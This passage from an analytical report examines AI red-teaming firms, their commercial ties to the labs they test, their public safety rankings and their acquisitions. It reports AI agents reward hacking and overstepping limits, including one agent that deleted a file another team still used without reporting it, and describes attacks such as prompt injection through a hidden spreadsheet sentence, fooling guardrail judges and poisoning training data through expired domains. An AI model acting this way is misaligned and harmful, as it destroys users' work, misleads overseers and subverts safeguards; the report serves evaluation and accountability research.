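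Critics thought the programme fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and could not read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

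Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is the assessor most like a commercial supplier. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned it down. A tester has another reason to stay on good terms with the company it tests if that company might buy it.

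### Kolter's and Hendrycks' ties

OpenAI is a customer of Gray Swan, whose chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board.

Under Transluce's agreement, the committee receives the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can bring it disputes about access or redactions. Kolter may therefore help decide how OpenAI treats one outside tester while he has an interest in another.

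There is a good case for having Kolter on OpenAI's safety committee, which needs somebody who understands how attackers break models. Few people understand this better. Boards don't usually choose a company's security suppliers, and his posts at both companies are not evidence that he has steered work to Gray Swan. But OpenAI employees choosing a supplier may know that a director co-founded Gray Swan, and Gray Swan may hesitate to embarrass a company that its co-founder helps to oversee.

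Link's announcement quotes Kolter as chief scientist without mentioning his seat on OpenAI's board, and OpenAI's 2025 account of its outside testing doesn't mention the connection either. The newer protocols for embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but Gray Swan is not one of the four assessors. Anthropic believes evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. That rule would not resolve Kolter's case, because he is a director of OpenAI and presumably owns part of Gray Swan, which tests its models.

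Dan Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan within days of the company's public launch to resolve a conflict of interest over the California AI safety bill he supported. This could mean that the conflict was real, or that he cared more about the bill than the money. Kolter, by contrast, still holds both of his positions.

### What the labs gain by choosing their testers

The main argument for contracts with labs is that they can give researchers access to models that subscribers cannot attack, such as early versions and those that have never learned to refuse. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even testing the finished model is too late, because a lab may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Apollo traces the attack on Hugging Face to a much earlier stage of development than the one outsiders usually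 see. A researcher who refused every contract could stay independent but could not examine that stage.

But a lab that grants access also chooses who receives it. It can hire the firm whose methods suit it, keep the questions narrow, and choose another supplier next time, all without having to ask anyone to hide a finding. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they get more access. Transluce can report a refusal, which makes a narrow test easier to recognise, but it cannot investigate what OpenAI does not let it see.

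The labs sometimes allow criticism. Jurkovic and colleagues judged Anthropic's risk report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic could have stopped the review but did not, and it had already begun giving METR deeper access. But METR is a nonprofit that does not rely on Anthropic's approval to attract commercial customers. Gray Swan would risk more by publishing an equally harsh verdict, because it could lose a customer and the system-card mentions that help it win others.

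## What the firms publish about their customers' models

Gray Swan took a risk of this kind on 1 December 2026, when it launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public website that ranks named models, including those of its own customers. Of the conditions for independent attack capacity, publication is the easiest for outsiders to check. Six questions help a reader judge what a firm has published:

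- Whose models did the firm test?
- Is the developer a customer, partner or investor?
- Does the firm name the models?
- Who paid for the test?
- Who saw the result first?
- Can anyone else repeat the test?

A harsh result about a customer is better evidence of a firm's independence than one about a developer that pays it nothing, because publishing it could lose the firm money. If the firm doesn't name the models, buyers can't use the result and the developer has little reason to object. A developer that sees the result before publication may fix the flaw, which is good for its users, but it may also argue for a more favorable score.

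### The tracker and its funding

The tracker has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. It measures jailbreaks, prompt injection, sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its user) and dark patterns (manipulative ways of steering the user). Anyone may reuse Gray Swan's charts and the data behind them.

Coverage varies by benchmark and by model. The two benchmarks on chemical and biological misuse include 54 models each, and the one on cheating includes 20. GPT-6.2 Astra's report has 16 results, and Gemini 4 Neon's has eight. Gray Swan writes that it publishes every result, so it presumably did not run the missing tests, but it still chooses which models to run on which tests.

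Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the company has a written conflict-of-interest policy and also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Some of the money for the public evaluations therefore probably comes from the companies in the rankings. This is a weaker tie than a fee for each test, since no developer is buying a particular score, but Gray Swan could not easily afford to lose all of these customers.

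The tracker also serves as advertising for Gray Swan, because a developer unhappy with its public score might well hire the company to find out why. On its sales page for model developers, Gray Swan offers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card".

### How the cheating test works

The launch drew most attention for its test of reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job properly. Faisal describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with each variant of a scenario run five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

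| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated | Developer's known ties to Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | OpenAI is a customer, and Kolter sits on its board |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Anthropic is a customer |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Google DeepMind is a customer |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | None reported for SpaceXAI |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Google DeepMind is a customer |

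Each score is an average over scenarios. If rⱼ is the share of runs in which the agent cheated in scenario j, the score is:

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₅) / 25

For GPT-6.2 Astra, the 25 shares must therefore add up to 0.2. One cheating run out of five in a single scenario would produce that total. Gemini 4 Neon's shares add up to 2, as they would if it cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23. Gemini 3.8 Flash's shares add up to 15.7, so it must have cheated in at least some runs of 16 or more scenarios.

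The order near the top is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If another model's interval is equally wide and the errors are independent, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 4.7 percentage points between the two. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon is 3.9 points, which is within that range. The gaps between these two models and Grok 4.7 are too large to explain this way.

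### Did the customers do better?

The seven best models in the cheating test all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both customers. OpenAI, which also has the personal tie, took the first four places. On their own, these rankings could lead a reader to suspect favoritism.

But Google DeepMind is also a customer, and had helped sponsor the Arena's prizes only weeks before. Its Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, all worse than the best seven models, and one of Google's models came last. Gray Swan designed and paid for the test, and could have left it out of the launch. Anthropic is a customer too, and its older Claude Opus 5 also scored poorly, at 14.1%.

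Nvidia's results also suggest that Gray Swan doesn't choose what it publishes to please its partners. The two companies are developing 12 more safety benchmarks together, yet Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst of all on indirect prompt injection. InternetUA reports that it had a 94.3% chance of failing at least once against 15 different attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3%, and the Claude models were not far behind.

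It is harder to say whether OpenAI deserves its first place, because Anthropic's models cheated more than OpenAI's in Gray Swan's test but less in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests of hacking ability. The institute has no security product to sell to either developer. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports the institute's results from 475 runs of each model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus and Claude Mythos Preview in 9.1% and 7.8%.

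The findings are compatible because the institute tested older models on different tasks. OpenAI had good reason to train its agents not to cheat after they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and it may have succeeded. Settling the matter would require a test of the newest models by someone without Gray Swan's ties. So far, the bad results are more persuasive than the good ones, because Gray Swan reported bad results for Google despite having a commercial reason not to.

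Gray Swan also has an interest unrelated to who its customers are. It sells training that makes open models harder to misuse, so it benefits when buyers hear that such models are unsafe. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported the launch under a headline that open models fared worst. The headline is a fair summary of the prompt-injection results but is wrong for cheating, where the two worst models were both closed and the four open ones scored between 16.6% and 44.1%.

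### Two entries in the changelog

On 2 December, the day after the launch, Gray Swan added prompt-injection results for "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)" to the tracker. In 2024, the company used the name Cygnet for its hardened version of Llama-3, so this is apparently a hardened version of Nvidia's model. If so, Gray Swan is scoring its own product on its own tracker, alongside the unprotected model, which came last.

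The label is accurate, and a buyer of Nvidia's model would want to know whether the hardening helps. But Gray Swan supplies both the attacks and the defence, so the comparison has the same weakness as testing with Shade before and after a customer installs Cygnal.

The other entry reads "Meta credit on Reward Hacking". Meta is also a customer, and the entry does not specify what Meta contributed, which might have been an idea, some code or an environment. Readers need to know, because a developer that helped to build a test would know more about it than its competitors do. Gray Swan did at least record that it added the credit, and when, which many companies would not have done.

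### Tests that nobody else can run

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. If a developer trains a model on the items, whether on purpose or by accident when collecting web data, the model's score rises, but its behaviour elsewhere may not change. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game, and that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

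Because Gray Swan keeps its 25 scenarios private, nobody outside the firm can check whether they are fair. The wording of the instructions can greatly change the result. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes how Dreadnode, another AI security firm, ran 22 frontier models on 23 hacking tasks with three versions of the instructions and had all 1,518 runs checked for cheating. The models cheated at a rate of 33.0% with no warning and 8.5% with a list of forbidden behaviours and a threat of automatic failure, though four of the models cheated more when warned. Readers of Gray Swan's tracker cannot see how clearly each scenario forbids the shortcut, so they cannot tell whether an agent was deceitful or had misunderstood its instructions.

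The items are not entirely private either. To test a closed model, Gray Swan normally has to send each scenario to the developer's servers, where the developer could keep a copy. Some developers promise their testers not to keep copies, and a paying customer or regular partner may get that promise more easily than a stranger would. The items are best hidden from developers of open models, because Gray Swan can run those models on its own machines.

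Other researchers can still measure the same behaviour with their own tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models from four developers on multi-step tasks in which an agent could skip a check or tamper with the code that scored it. The nonprofit FAR.AI has run a public ranking of safeguards against misuse since July, announced in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). If different teams rank the models in the same order using their own tests, the secrecy of each team's test items matters less. Gray Swan could also publish old scenarios when it replaces them, or let a government institute inspect the current ones.

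Anyone making such a comparison needs to know what each team counted. Faisal reports that attackers beat Nvidia's model in "94.3% of 15 attempts". This figure is the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds, though the wording could be read as 14 successes in 15 attempts. If the attacks were independent and equally strong, each would have succeeded about 17% of the time.

### HiddenLayer's disclosures of 2025

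HiddenLayer has published findings about named models without ranking them. In April 2025 it announced that one technique had bypassed the safety training of models from eight developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba. The company named the model versions and printed examples, so anyone with an ordinary account could try them that day. It claimed that the technique worked on every model, in some cases after small changes, but did not measure how often the technique failed.

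HiddenLayer included Microsoft's Copilot on the list even though it scans the models in Microsoft's catalogue and Microsoft's venture fund had co-led its $50 million round in 2023. It probably risked little by naming Copilot, since the flaw affects eight developers and doesn't single out Microsoft for embarrassment.

In October 2025, days after OpenAI released a free set of guardrails that developers could add to their applications, HiddenLayer's researchers showed that they could get both jailbreaks and hidden instructions past them. The guardrails used a language model as the judge, and an attacker could fool the judge as well as the model it was protecting. The finding meant that developers should not rely on the guardrails alone.

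HiddenLayer sells a rival product, so it had a commercial reason to attack OpenAI's. The finding was still useful, and others could check it because OpenAI's software was public. Neither of HiddenLayer's posts quotes a reply from a developer, so readers cannot learn from them which developers accepted the finding or what they changed.

### Haize Labs and the developers it named

Haize Labs began publishing about named models almost as soon as it was founded. In February 2024, it and Hugging Face published a ranking of models by their resistance to attack. That April, days after Meta released Llama 3, Haize Labs published a simple way to get harmful answers from the model. A new firm with few customers can build a reputation this way at little risk.

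Haize Labs' October 2024 paper on attacks written in random codes went further by reporting success rates for named models that companies were paying to use. The highest rate was for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper also described the method in enough detail for other researchers to repeat it, though developers have since replaced the models.

In February 2025 Anthropic publicly thanked Haize Labs, along with Gray Swan and the UK institute, for attacking prototypes of a new guardrail, which suggests that it had not taken much offence. A developer may prefer to hire people who have already shown that they can break its model. A critical paper can therefore both annoy and impress a possible customer, so such firms have commercial reasons to publish criticism as well as to avoid it.

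The table applies four of the questions to these publications.

| Publication | Were the models or products named? | Ties to the developers tested | Who paid | Can others repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's tracker, 2026 | Yes | Several are customers, and Nvidia is a partner | Gray Swan | No, because the items are private |
| HiddenLayer on eight developers, April 2025 | Yes | Microsoft was a customer, and its fund an investor | HiddenLayer | Yes, on the versions of that time |
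| HiddenLayer on OpenAI's guardrails, October 2025 | Yes | They sell or offer competing guardrails | HiddenLayer | Yes, on the version of that time |
| Haize Labs on random codes, October 2024 | Yes | Anthropic later used the firm as a tester | Haize Labs | Yes, while the models remain available |

It is hardest for outsiders to find out who saw the result first. TechCrunch asked six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, for comment on the tracker, but neither InternetUA nor Faisal reports whether any of the six had seen its scores before the launch.

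### Findings that leave no trace

In every case in the table, the firm chose and paid for the test, and no customer contract restricted publication of the finding. The firms also do private work under contracts that can keep the results secret.

When a firm publishes flaws in its customers' models, it shows that it is sometimes willing to criticise a customer, but readers cannot tell whether it has withheld other findings. A firm that has published six serious flaws may have found only those six, or it may have found 30 and kept 24 secret, and the public record would be the same. A longer list would not resolve this uncertainty, because a firm that finds more flaws will usually publish more and withhold more.

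Developers' own reports do not supply the missing information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) covers one developer whose outside testers included Gray Swan's Arena, FAR.AI and Pattern Labs. The company could review and redact the testers' work before they published it, and it wrote its own summary of their main findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study of how companies respond to outside evaluations, also relies on publicly available evidence. If a tester finds a flaw in private and the developer quietly ignores it, such a study will include neither the finding nor the response.

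Private testing can also affect public scores. If one of two developers with equally weak models hires Gray Swan, learns which of its agent's behaviours count as cheating, and corrects them before the public test, it will rank higher than the developer without a contract, even though Gray Swan has done it no favours. Its agent really will behave better, at least in situations like those in the test, but a buyer who reads the ranking will not know that only one developer had a chance to prepare.

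By Gray Swan's own totals, the Arena has tested 147 models and the tracker has reports on 78, so at least 69 tested models have no report. The summary of November's Hazard Hunt lists 26 tested models, but its ranking includes only 24. Both gaps may be harmless. Many of the 147 models are old, some may be versions that no developer released, and a contest may include the same model with and without a guardrail. An outsider can't tell these cases from one in which a sponsor asked to be left out.

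Medicine had the same problem with drug trials, and journals began requiring researchers to register trials before they start, so that others can see which ones go unpublished. A security firm could do something similar without naming customers by reporting each year how many private tests it ran, how many revealed a serious flaw, and how many of those flaws it has since been allowed to publish.

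## Who bought the firms and why

A new owner can also decide to keep a firm's findings private. Four of the six firms in the founders' table were sold between August 2024 and September 2026. The table below lists those sales in order, along with those of four comparable firms. Any prices it gives come from the buyers' filings or announcements.

| Buyer and firm | Announced | Completed | Price | Where the firm went |
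|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, Robust Intelligence | August 2024 | September 2024 | Not disclosed, but probably no more than $293 million | Cisco Security Cloud |
| Palo Alto Networks, Protect AI | April 2025 | 22 July 2025 | $634.5 million | Prisma AIRS |
| Snyk, Invariant Labs | 24 June 2025 | Announced as complete | Not disclosed | AI Trust Platform and Snyk Labs |
| SentinelOne, Prompt Security | 5 August 2025 | 5 September 2025 | About $180 million | Singularity |
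| F5, CalypsoAI | 11 September 2025 | Expected by 30 September 2025 | $180 million | F5's application security products |
| Check Point, Lakera | 16 September 2025 | Last quarter of 2025 | About $190 million, net of cash | Check Point's AI security centre |
| OpenAI, Promptfoo | 9 March 2026 | Subject to conditions when announced | Not disclosed | OpenAI Frontier |
| Beacon, Haize Labs | 17 September 2026 | Announced as complete | Not disclosed | Beacon's research group |

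### Cisco and Robust Intelligence

When Cisco, which makes networking equipment and security software, agreed to buy Robust Intelligence, its investment arm had been funding the startup for two years, according to CX Today. Investors usually learn a good deal about a company's customers and finances, so Cisco could probably judge better than other bidders what the firm was worth.

Cisco (2024) announced that it would add Robust Intelligence's technology to the security and networking products that already carry its customers' data. A startup selling an AI firewall has to persuade each customer to route requests through it, whereas Cisco could add the same checks to equipment its customers had already installed. Cisco also expected to see all of their AI traffic.

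The price of Robust Intelligence is uncertain. *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, by the market research firm Forrester, estimates it at about $500 million. But Cisco (2025) reported paying $293 million in total for the acquisitions it completed in the year to 26 July 2025, and it had completed this one by 24 September 2024. Robust Intelligence therefore probably cost less than $293 million, unless it was Cisco's only acquisition that year. The total may leave out money that Cisco promised to employees who stayed.

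### Palo Alto Networks and Protect AI

When Palo Alto Networks, one of the largest security companies, agreed to buy Protect AI in April 2025, the press could say only that the price was probably several hundred million dollars. Palo Alto Networks' *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to American regulators, later gave the figure as $634.5 million, nearly all of it in cash. The report also breaks down what the company thought it had bought:

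| Part of the price | Amount |
|---|---|
| Goodwill | $515.8 million |
| Technology | $70.0 million |
| Cash that Protect AI held | $50.5 million |
| Other liabilities, less other assets | −$1.8 million |

Goodwill is the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to any particular asset. Palo Alto Networks attributes the goodwill in its purchase of Protect AI mainly to the startup's workforce and to the benefits of building the startup's technology into its own products. The existing technology made up only 11% of the price, and Palo Alto Networks expects it to be useful for five years.

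The breakdown includes no value for Protect AI's customers. When Palo Alto Networks bought part of IBM's security business the same year, it valued the acquired customer relationships at $464 million. It evidently wanted IBM's customers, but with Protect AI it paid mostly for people and for what Palo Alto's own sales force could do with their work. Accounting rules exaggerate the contrast a little, because a buyer cannot list a workforce as a separate asset and must include its value in goodwill.

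Protect AI's technology went into Prisma AIRS, a new product that combines model scanning, red teaming, guardrails and protection for agents. Calcalist's *Palo Alto Networks to buy Protect AI for estimated hundreds of millions* predicted that the deal would start a wave of acquisitions. It named Prompt Security, Lasso and Apex among Protect AI's main competitors, and by that autumn two of the three had buyers.

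### Snyk, SentinelOne and F5

Snyk, which helps programmers find security flaws in their code, bought Invariant Labs about a year after the firm left ETH Zurich. SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025) reports that the price was undisclosed. Snyk (2025) wanted to offer customers a single platform that covered both new threats to AI agents and older kinds of flaw, and to add researchers to its laboratory, Snyk Labs.

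SentinelOne's main product, Singularity, monitors company networks for intruders. Buying Prompt Security added a way to monitor and protect employees who use AI applications, which is less related to attack research than Invariant's work was. The Israeli newspaper Globes estimated the price at $250 million to $300 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025). But SentinelOne's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to regulators, lists about $180 million in cash and shares.

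The purchase seems to have paid off quickly. In August 2026, Calcalist's *SentinelOne’s $24.4 million restructuring charge hits profits as AI security ARR triples* reported that SentinelOne's recurring revenue from AI security had tripled, and that Prompt Security was one of the fastest-growing parts of that business. The company's total revenue rose 21% over the year.

F5, which sells equipment and software that keep applications fast and secure, bought CalypsoAI to test customers' AI systems and put guardrails around them. It paid $180 million, more than four times what CalypsoAI had raised from investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025). That was only about three weeks' revenue for F5, which told its shareholders not to expect a material effect on its results.

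### Check Point and Lakera

Check Point announced its purchase of Lakera in September. CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera* lists three other purchases by security companies earlier that month, including F5's. Check Point already sold tools to control how employees use chatbots and to stop confidential data from leaking, but it lacked a strong product for protecting the AI applications and agents its customers were building.

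Check Point's chief executive, Nadav Zafrir, said the company chose Lakera for its precision and its speed at scale. Check Point (2025) advertised a detection rate above 98% with fewer than 0.5% false positives, but *BELLS-O* later found far worse performance at the default settings. Check Point also promoted Lakera's 11 employees with doctorates and the attack records from Gandalf, which rivals cannot copy.

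After buying Lakera, Check Point made it the base of a new centre for AI security research and put the Check Point name on Lakera's two main products. Forrester estimated the price at about $300 million. Check Point later reported paying about $190 million, after subtracting Lakera's cash.

### Why the press estimates were too high

For all four firms with both a press or analyst estimate and a company figure, the estimate is higher. It is slightly higher for Protect AI, which Forrester put at $650 million, and much higher for Lakera, Prompt Security and probably Robust Intelligence.

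Some of the difference may come from what each figure includes. Palo Alto Networks gave Protect AI's employees share awards worth $106.5 million to replace their awards in the startup. It counted only $27.1 million of this toward the price, because the other $79.4 million was for work the employees had yet to do. With the full awards included, the purchase cost about $714 million. A journalist who hears a total that includes all such awards from someone close to a deal may accurately report a number well above the company's own.

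Sellers and their investors like a high price to circulate because it makes their next company easier to fund. An estimated sale price is therefore not a reliable measure of how much a buyer values attack research.

The estimates matter less for the industry as a whole. Forrester counts eight vendors that spent more than $2 billion on AI security startups in 18 months, and its individual prices add up to roughly $2.6 billion. Replacing four of those prices with the companies' own figures, and using $293 million for Robust Intelligence, brings the total to between $2.1 billion and $2.2 billion, so Forrester's headline figure is about right. Three of the remaining prices are unconfirmed. One is the $260 million that CrowdStrike reportedly agreed to pay for Pangea, a guardrail maker. CRN's *CrowdStrike To Expand AI Security Portfolio With Deal To Acquire Pangea* (2025) cites The Wall Street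 Journal for that figure.

The eight AI startups on Forrester's list cost a lot for such a young field, but the total was small for the buyers. In July 2025, Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay about $25 billion, more than ten times that total, for CyberArk, whose software controls who can log in to which systems.

### Bundling

Large vendors want to sell one platform that covers most of a customer's security needs. Palo Alto Networks says its strategy is to help customers consolidate "disparate point products", meaning products that each do one job. Many customers want this too, because every new supplier adds a contract to negotiate, a security review, and another screen of alerts to watch. A hospital's security team, for example, may not have time to run a separate guardrail.

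Bundling can also cause a startup with the best attack researchers in the field to lose sales to a mediocre firewall feature. If a startup charged the hospital $100,000 a year for a guardrail, and the hospital's firewall supplier offered one for an extra $30,000, the startup would have to show that its product was clearly better. That is hard to do, because vendors' advertised detection rates can differ widely from the results of outside tests, and few hospitals can run their own adaptive attacks. Buyers who can't measure quality usually choose the cheaper and more convenient product.

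A large vendor can also earn far more from the same technology. Check Point says it protects more than 100,000 organisations. If 2% of them paid an extra $20,000 a year for Lakera's protection, the $40 million in annual revenue would cover the purchase price in just under five years, before costs. An independent Lakera would have had to find those 2,000 customers with its own sales staff.

Forrester adds that the buyers lacked time and specialists and mostly wanted to avoid being the only major vendor with nothing to sell for AI security. That fear would help explain why so many deals came within a few months of each other. Once two or three competitors had bought a startup, the rest had fewer good ones to choose from.

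Testing loses some of its value as a separate product when it is sold in a bundle. Prisma AIRS includes both red teaming and the guardrail a customer would turn on after a worrying test result. Forrester advises security chiefs to ask vendors whether AI security will be included in the platform or cost extra. If it is included, the vendor earns nothing more from a more thorough test and has to weigh funding for the research behind it against all its other spending.

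### Why the firms sold

Investors in a startup cannot easily sell their shares until the company is bought or listed on a stock exchange, and venture capital funds generally have to return money to their own backers within about ten years. Most of the firms in the table were small and young, so a sale was the realistic choice.

Palo Alto Networks paid about 5.8 times what Protect AI had raised, and Check Point about 6.3 times what Lakera had raised by 2024. Investors receive only part of the sale price, because founders and employees also own shares. If investors had put $30 million into a firm for 60% of its shares, a sale at $190 million would bring them $114 million, or 3.8 times their money. That is a good return over a few years, and it is certain, whereas the startup might be in a much weaker position once every large vendor has its own guardrail.

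Forrester also mentions pressure from tight security budgets and from governments that increasingly wanted suppliers to keep data and staff within their own countries. Meeting that demand is expensive for a firm with a few dozen employees, but joining a company with offices in most of those countries solves the problem immediately.

These reasons have little to do with the quality of a firm's attack research. A startup that publishes excellent work on frontier models might still have to sell because its investors' fund is near the end of its term or its customers prefer to buy from Cisco.

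### OpenAI and Promptfoo

Promptfoo makes software, much of it open source, that automatically attacks AI applications during development and reports where they fail. More than a quarter of the Fortune 500 use its tools, according to OpenAI (2026). Kovacs reports in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* that the firm had raised over $23 million and that investors reportedly valued it at $86 million in July 2025.

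OpenAI wanted Promptfoo for Frontier, its platform for companies that build and run AI agents. Those companies need to test their agents before using them, and to keep records for auditors and regulators. OpenAI planned to build automated red teaming into the platform, the same bundling strategy the security vendors follow.

Promptfoo's users, however, test models from many developers, including OpenAI. A bank might use the software to choose between an assistant built on OpenAI's model and one built on Anthropic's. OpenAI would then own the tool used to compare its product with a rival's. It could decide which attacks the software runs by default, and it would know those attacks well when training its next model. If it also had access to results from the paid version, it might learn where its competitors' models fail and which companies are considering them.

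OpenAI may do none of this. It promised in its announcement to keep developing the open-source project, which offers some protection because outsiders can inspect the attacks and continue with their own copy of the code if they dislike OpenAI's changes. But it made no commitment there about how it will handle the results of tests on rival models. A bank that wants a neutral comparison now has a reason to check the tool as well as the models.

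### Beacon and Haize Labs

Beacon Software, based in Toronto, buys small software companies and adds AI to their products. Its 45 companies serve more than 22,000 businesses and institutions, "from campgrounds to construction companies". Beacon owned just over 30 companies when it raised $225 million in June 2026, and it bought Haize Labs 14 weeks later.

BetaKit's *Beacon buys New York’s Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Air Canada, Deloitte and Epic Games among Haize Labs' past clients. Beacon was attracted partly by the help Haize Labs had given to family restaurants and immigration law firms. Beacon's chief executive, Nilam Ganenthiran, wrote that the hard part of bringing AI to such businesses is making it reliable enough to depend on every day.

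The whole team became Beacon's applied AI research group. Dina reports that Leonard Tang will lead work on the AI system that Beacon installs across its companies. Tang explained the sale by saying that the Fortune 500 "will have no shortage of AI", and that the harder problem is to make AI useful for everyone else. He may well be sincere, since the firm had earlier worked for small businesses. His explanation would also fit a firm that had struggled to compete for large customers once Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Check Point had similar products. Outsiders cannot tell without the price whether investors made money or Beacon rescued a struggling company.

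### Why HiddenLayer and Gray Swan are still independent

Both firms raised large rounds in 2026, so neither had to sell that year to pay its staff. HiddenLayer's recurring revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year, which gives its investors a good reason to wait. It has also become expensive to buy. With $155 million in funding, it would cost about $900 million at the ratio of price to funding that Palo Alto Networks paid for Protect AI, more than any known price in the table.

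Many of the obvious buyers have already bought a competing startup. Cisco doesn't need a second AI firewall, and vendors have started to look for other products. In 2026 Cisco bought Astrix Security, which manages AI agents' access to company systems, for an estimated $400 million, according to Calcalist's *Cisco acquires AI security startup Astrix for $400 million*.

Gray Swan has another reason to stay independent, since several rival labs pay it to attack their models. If OpenAI bought it, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would probably stop giving it their unreleased models, and it would lose much of its business. A security vendor could buy Gray Swan without that problem, but the vendor could bundle a guardrail with its firewall more easily than it could bundle work for a few frontier labs. Gray Swan can also reach enterprise customers through Snowflake's platform without being acquired.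 Fredrikson and Kolter have university posts, so they may be in less of a hurry to sell their shares than founders who depend on their company for a living.

These reasons could stop applying quickly. The investors who put $100 million into HiddenLayer will want several times that back, and the money will most likely come from a sale to a larger company unless the firm can list its shares.

### One flaw and three kinds of owner

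The buyers in the table are security vendors, an AI developer and a company that uses AI. Each kind has its own conflict of interest, which would show in how it handled the same discovery. Suppose a startup's researchers find that a sentence hidden in a spreadsheet makes agents built on four developers' models email the file to a stranger.

A security vendor such as Cisco or Check Point builds none of the four models, so it can name them all. Publishing the flaw would even be good advertising if the vendor's guardrail blocks the attack. If the guardrail misses it, the vendor has a reason to delay publication until it fixes its product, or to leave that product out of the test. This conflict of interest concerns how well the vendor's own defences work, and it affects customers who rely on the same company to test and protect their agents.

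Ownership by an AI developer damages a tester's access and credibility, however honestly the tester behaves. The developer would be embarrassed by the failure of its own model and would benefit from the failures of the other three. It could fix its own model first and tell its rivals later. Even if it published everything promptly and fairly, many readers would suspect the results, and the rivals would be reluctant to let its researchers test anything before release.

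Beacon doesn't develop models or sell guardrails. It would probably limit what the agents in its products can do with a spreadsheet and perhaps report the flaw to the developers whose models it uses. Its interests conflict with the public's mainly over how the researchers spend their time. Beacon pays them to make its software reliable, so it has little reason to let them spend a month testing whether the attack also works on models that none of its companies use, or writing it up so that other organizations, such as hospitals, can protect themselves.

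## What became of staff, research and tools after the sales

Cisco has owned Robust Intelligence since September 2024, longer than the other buyers have owned their startups. Papers published a few weeks after a sale usually describe work done before it, so this acquisition provides the best evidence of what attack researchers do under a new owner.

### Robust Intelligence's researchers at Cisco

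Yaron Singer, Kojin Oshiba and Hyrum Anderson all went from the startup to Cisco. Singer is a vice president there. Oshiba started as a director of engineering for AI, according to The Org's *Kojin Oshiba*. Gold House's *Kojin Oshiba* now describes him as leading Cisco's AI organisation, which may reflect a promotion or may overstate the same job. Anderson, who had been the startup's chief technology officer, was a senior director of AI and security in early 2026, according to Splunk's *Hyrum Anderson's Blog Posts*. He founded Microsoft's AI red team before joining the startup, according to Cisco's *Hyrum Anderson*.

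Before the sale, the firm's researchers invented attacks. Singer co-wrote the paper on Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which uses one language model to search for attacks on another. In 2023 Anderson co-wrote *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* with Carlini, Tramèr and others. Many collections of training images are lists of web addresses, and some of the listed domains will have expired. An attacker can buy those domains and serve altered pictures to anyone who downloads the collection later. The researchers estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large collections. Many developers shared this weakness, and researchers could study it without a developer's permission.

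Cisco writes that Robust Intelligence is now at the core of AI Defense, its product for testing and protecting customers' AI systems, and Foundation AI, a research group that mostly builds AI for defenders. Singer's posts on the company blog are about Foundation AI. One of them, Cisco's *Foundation-sec-8B-Reasoning*, introduces a free language model for security work. In January 2026 the group released tools that help AI agents gather evidence and carry out security tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco Foundation AI debuts agentic security tools to protect autonomous AI systems* (2026).

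### The DeepSeek R1 test

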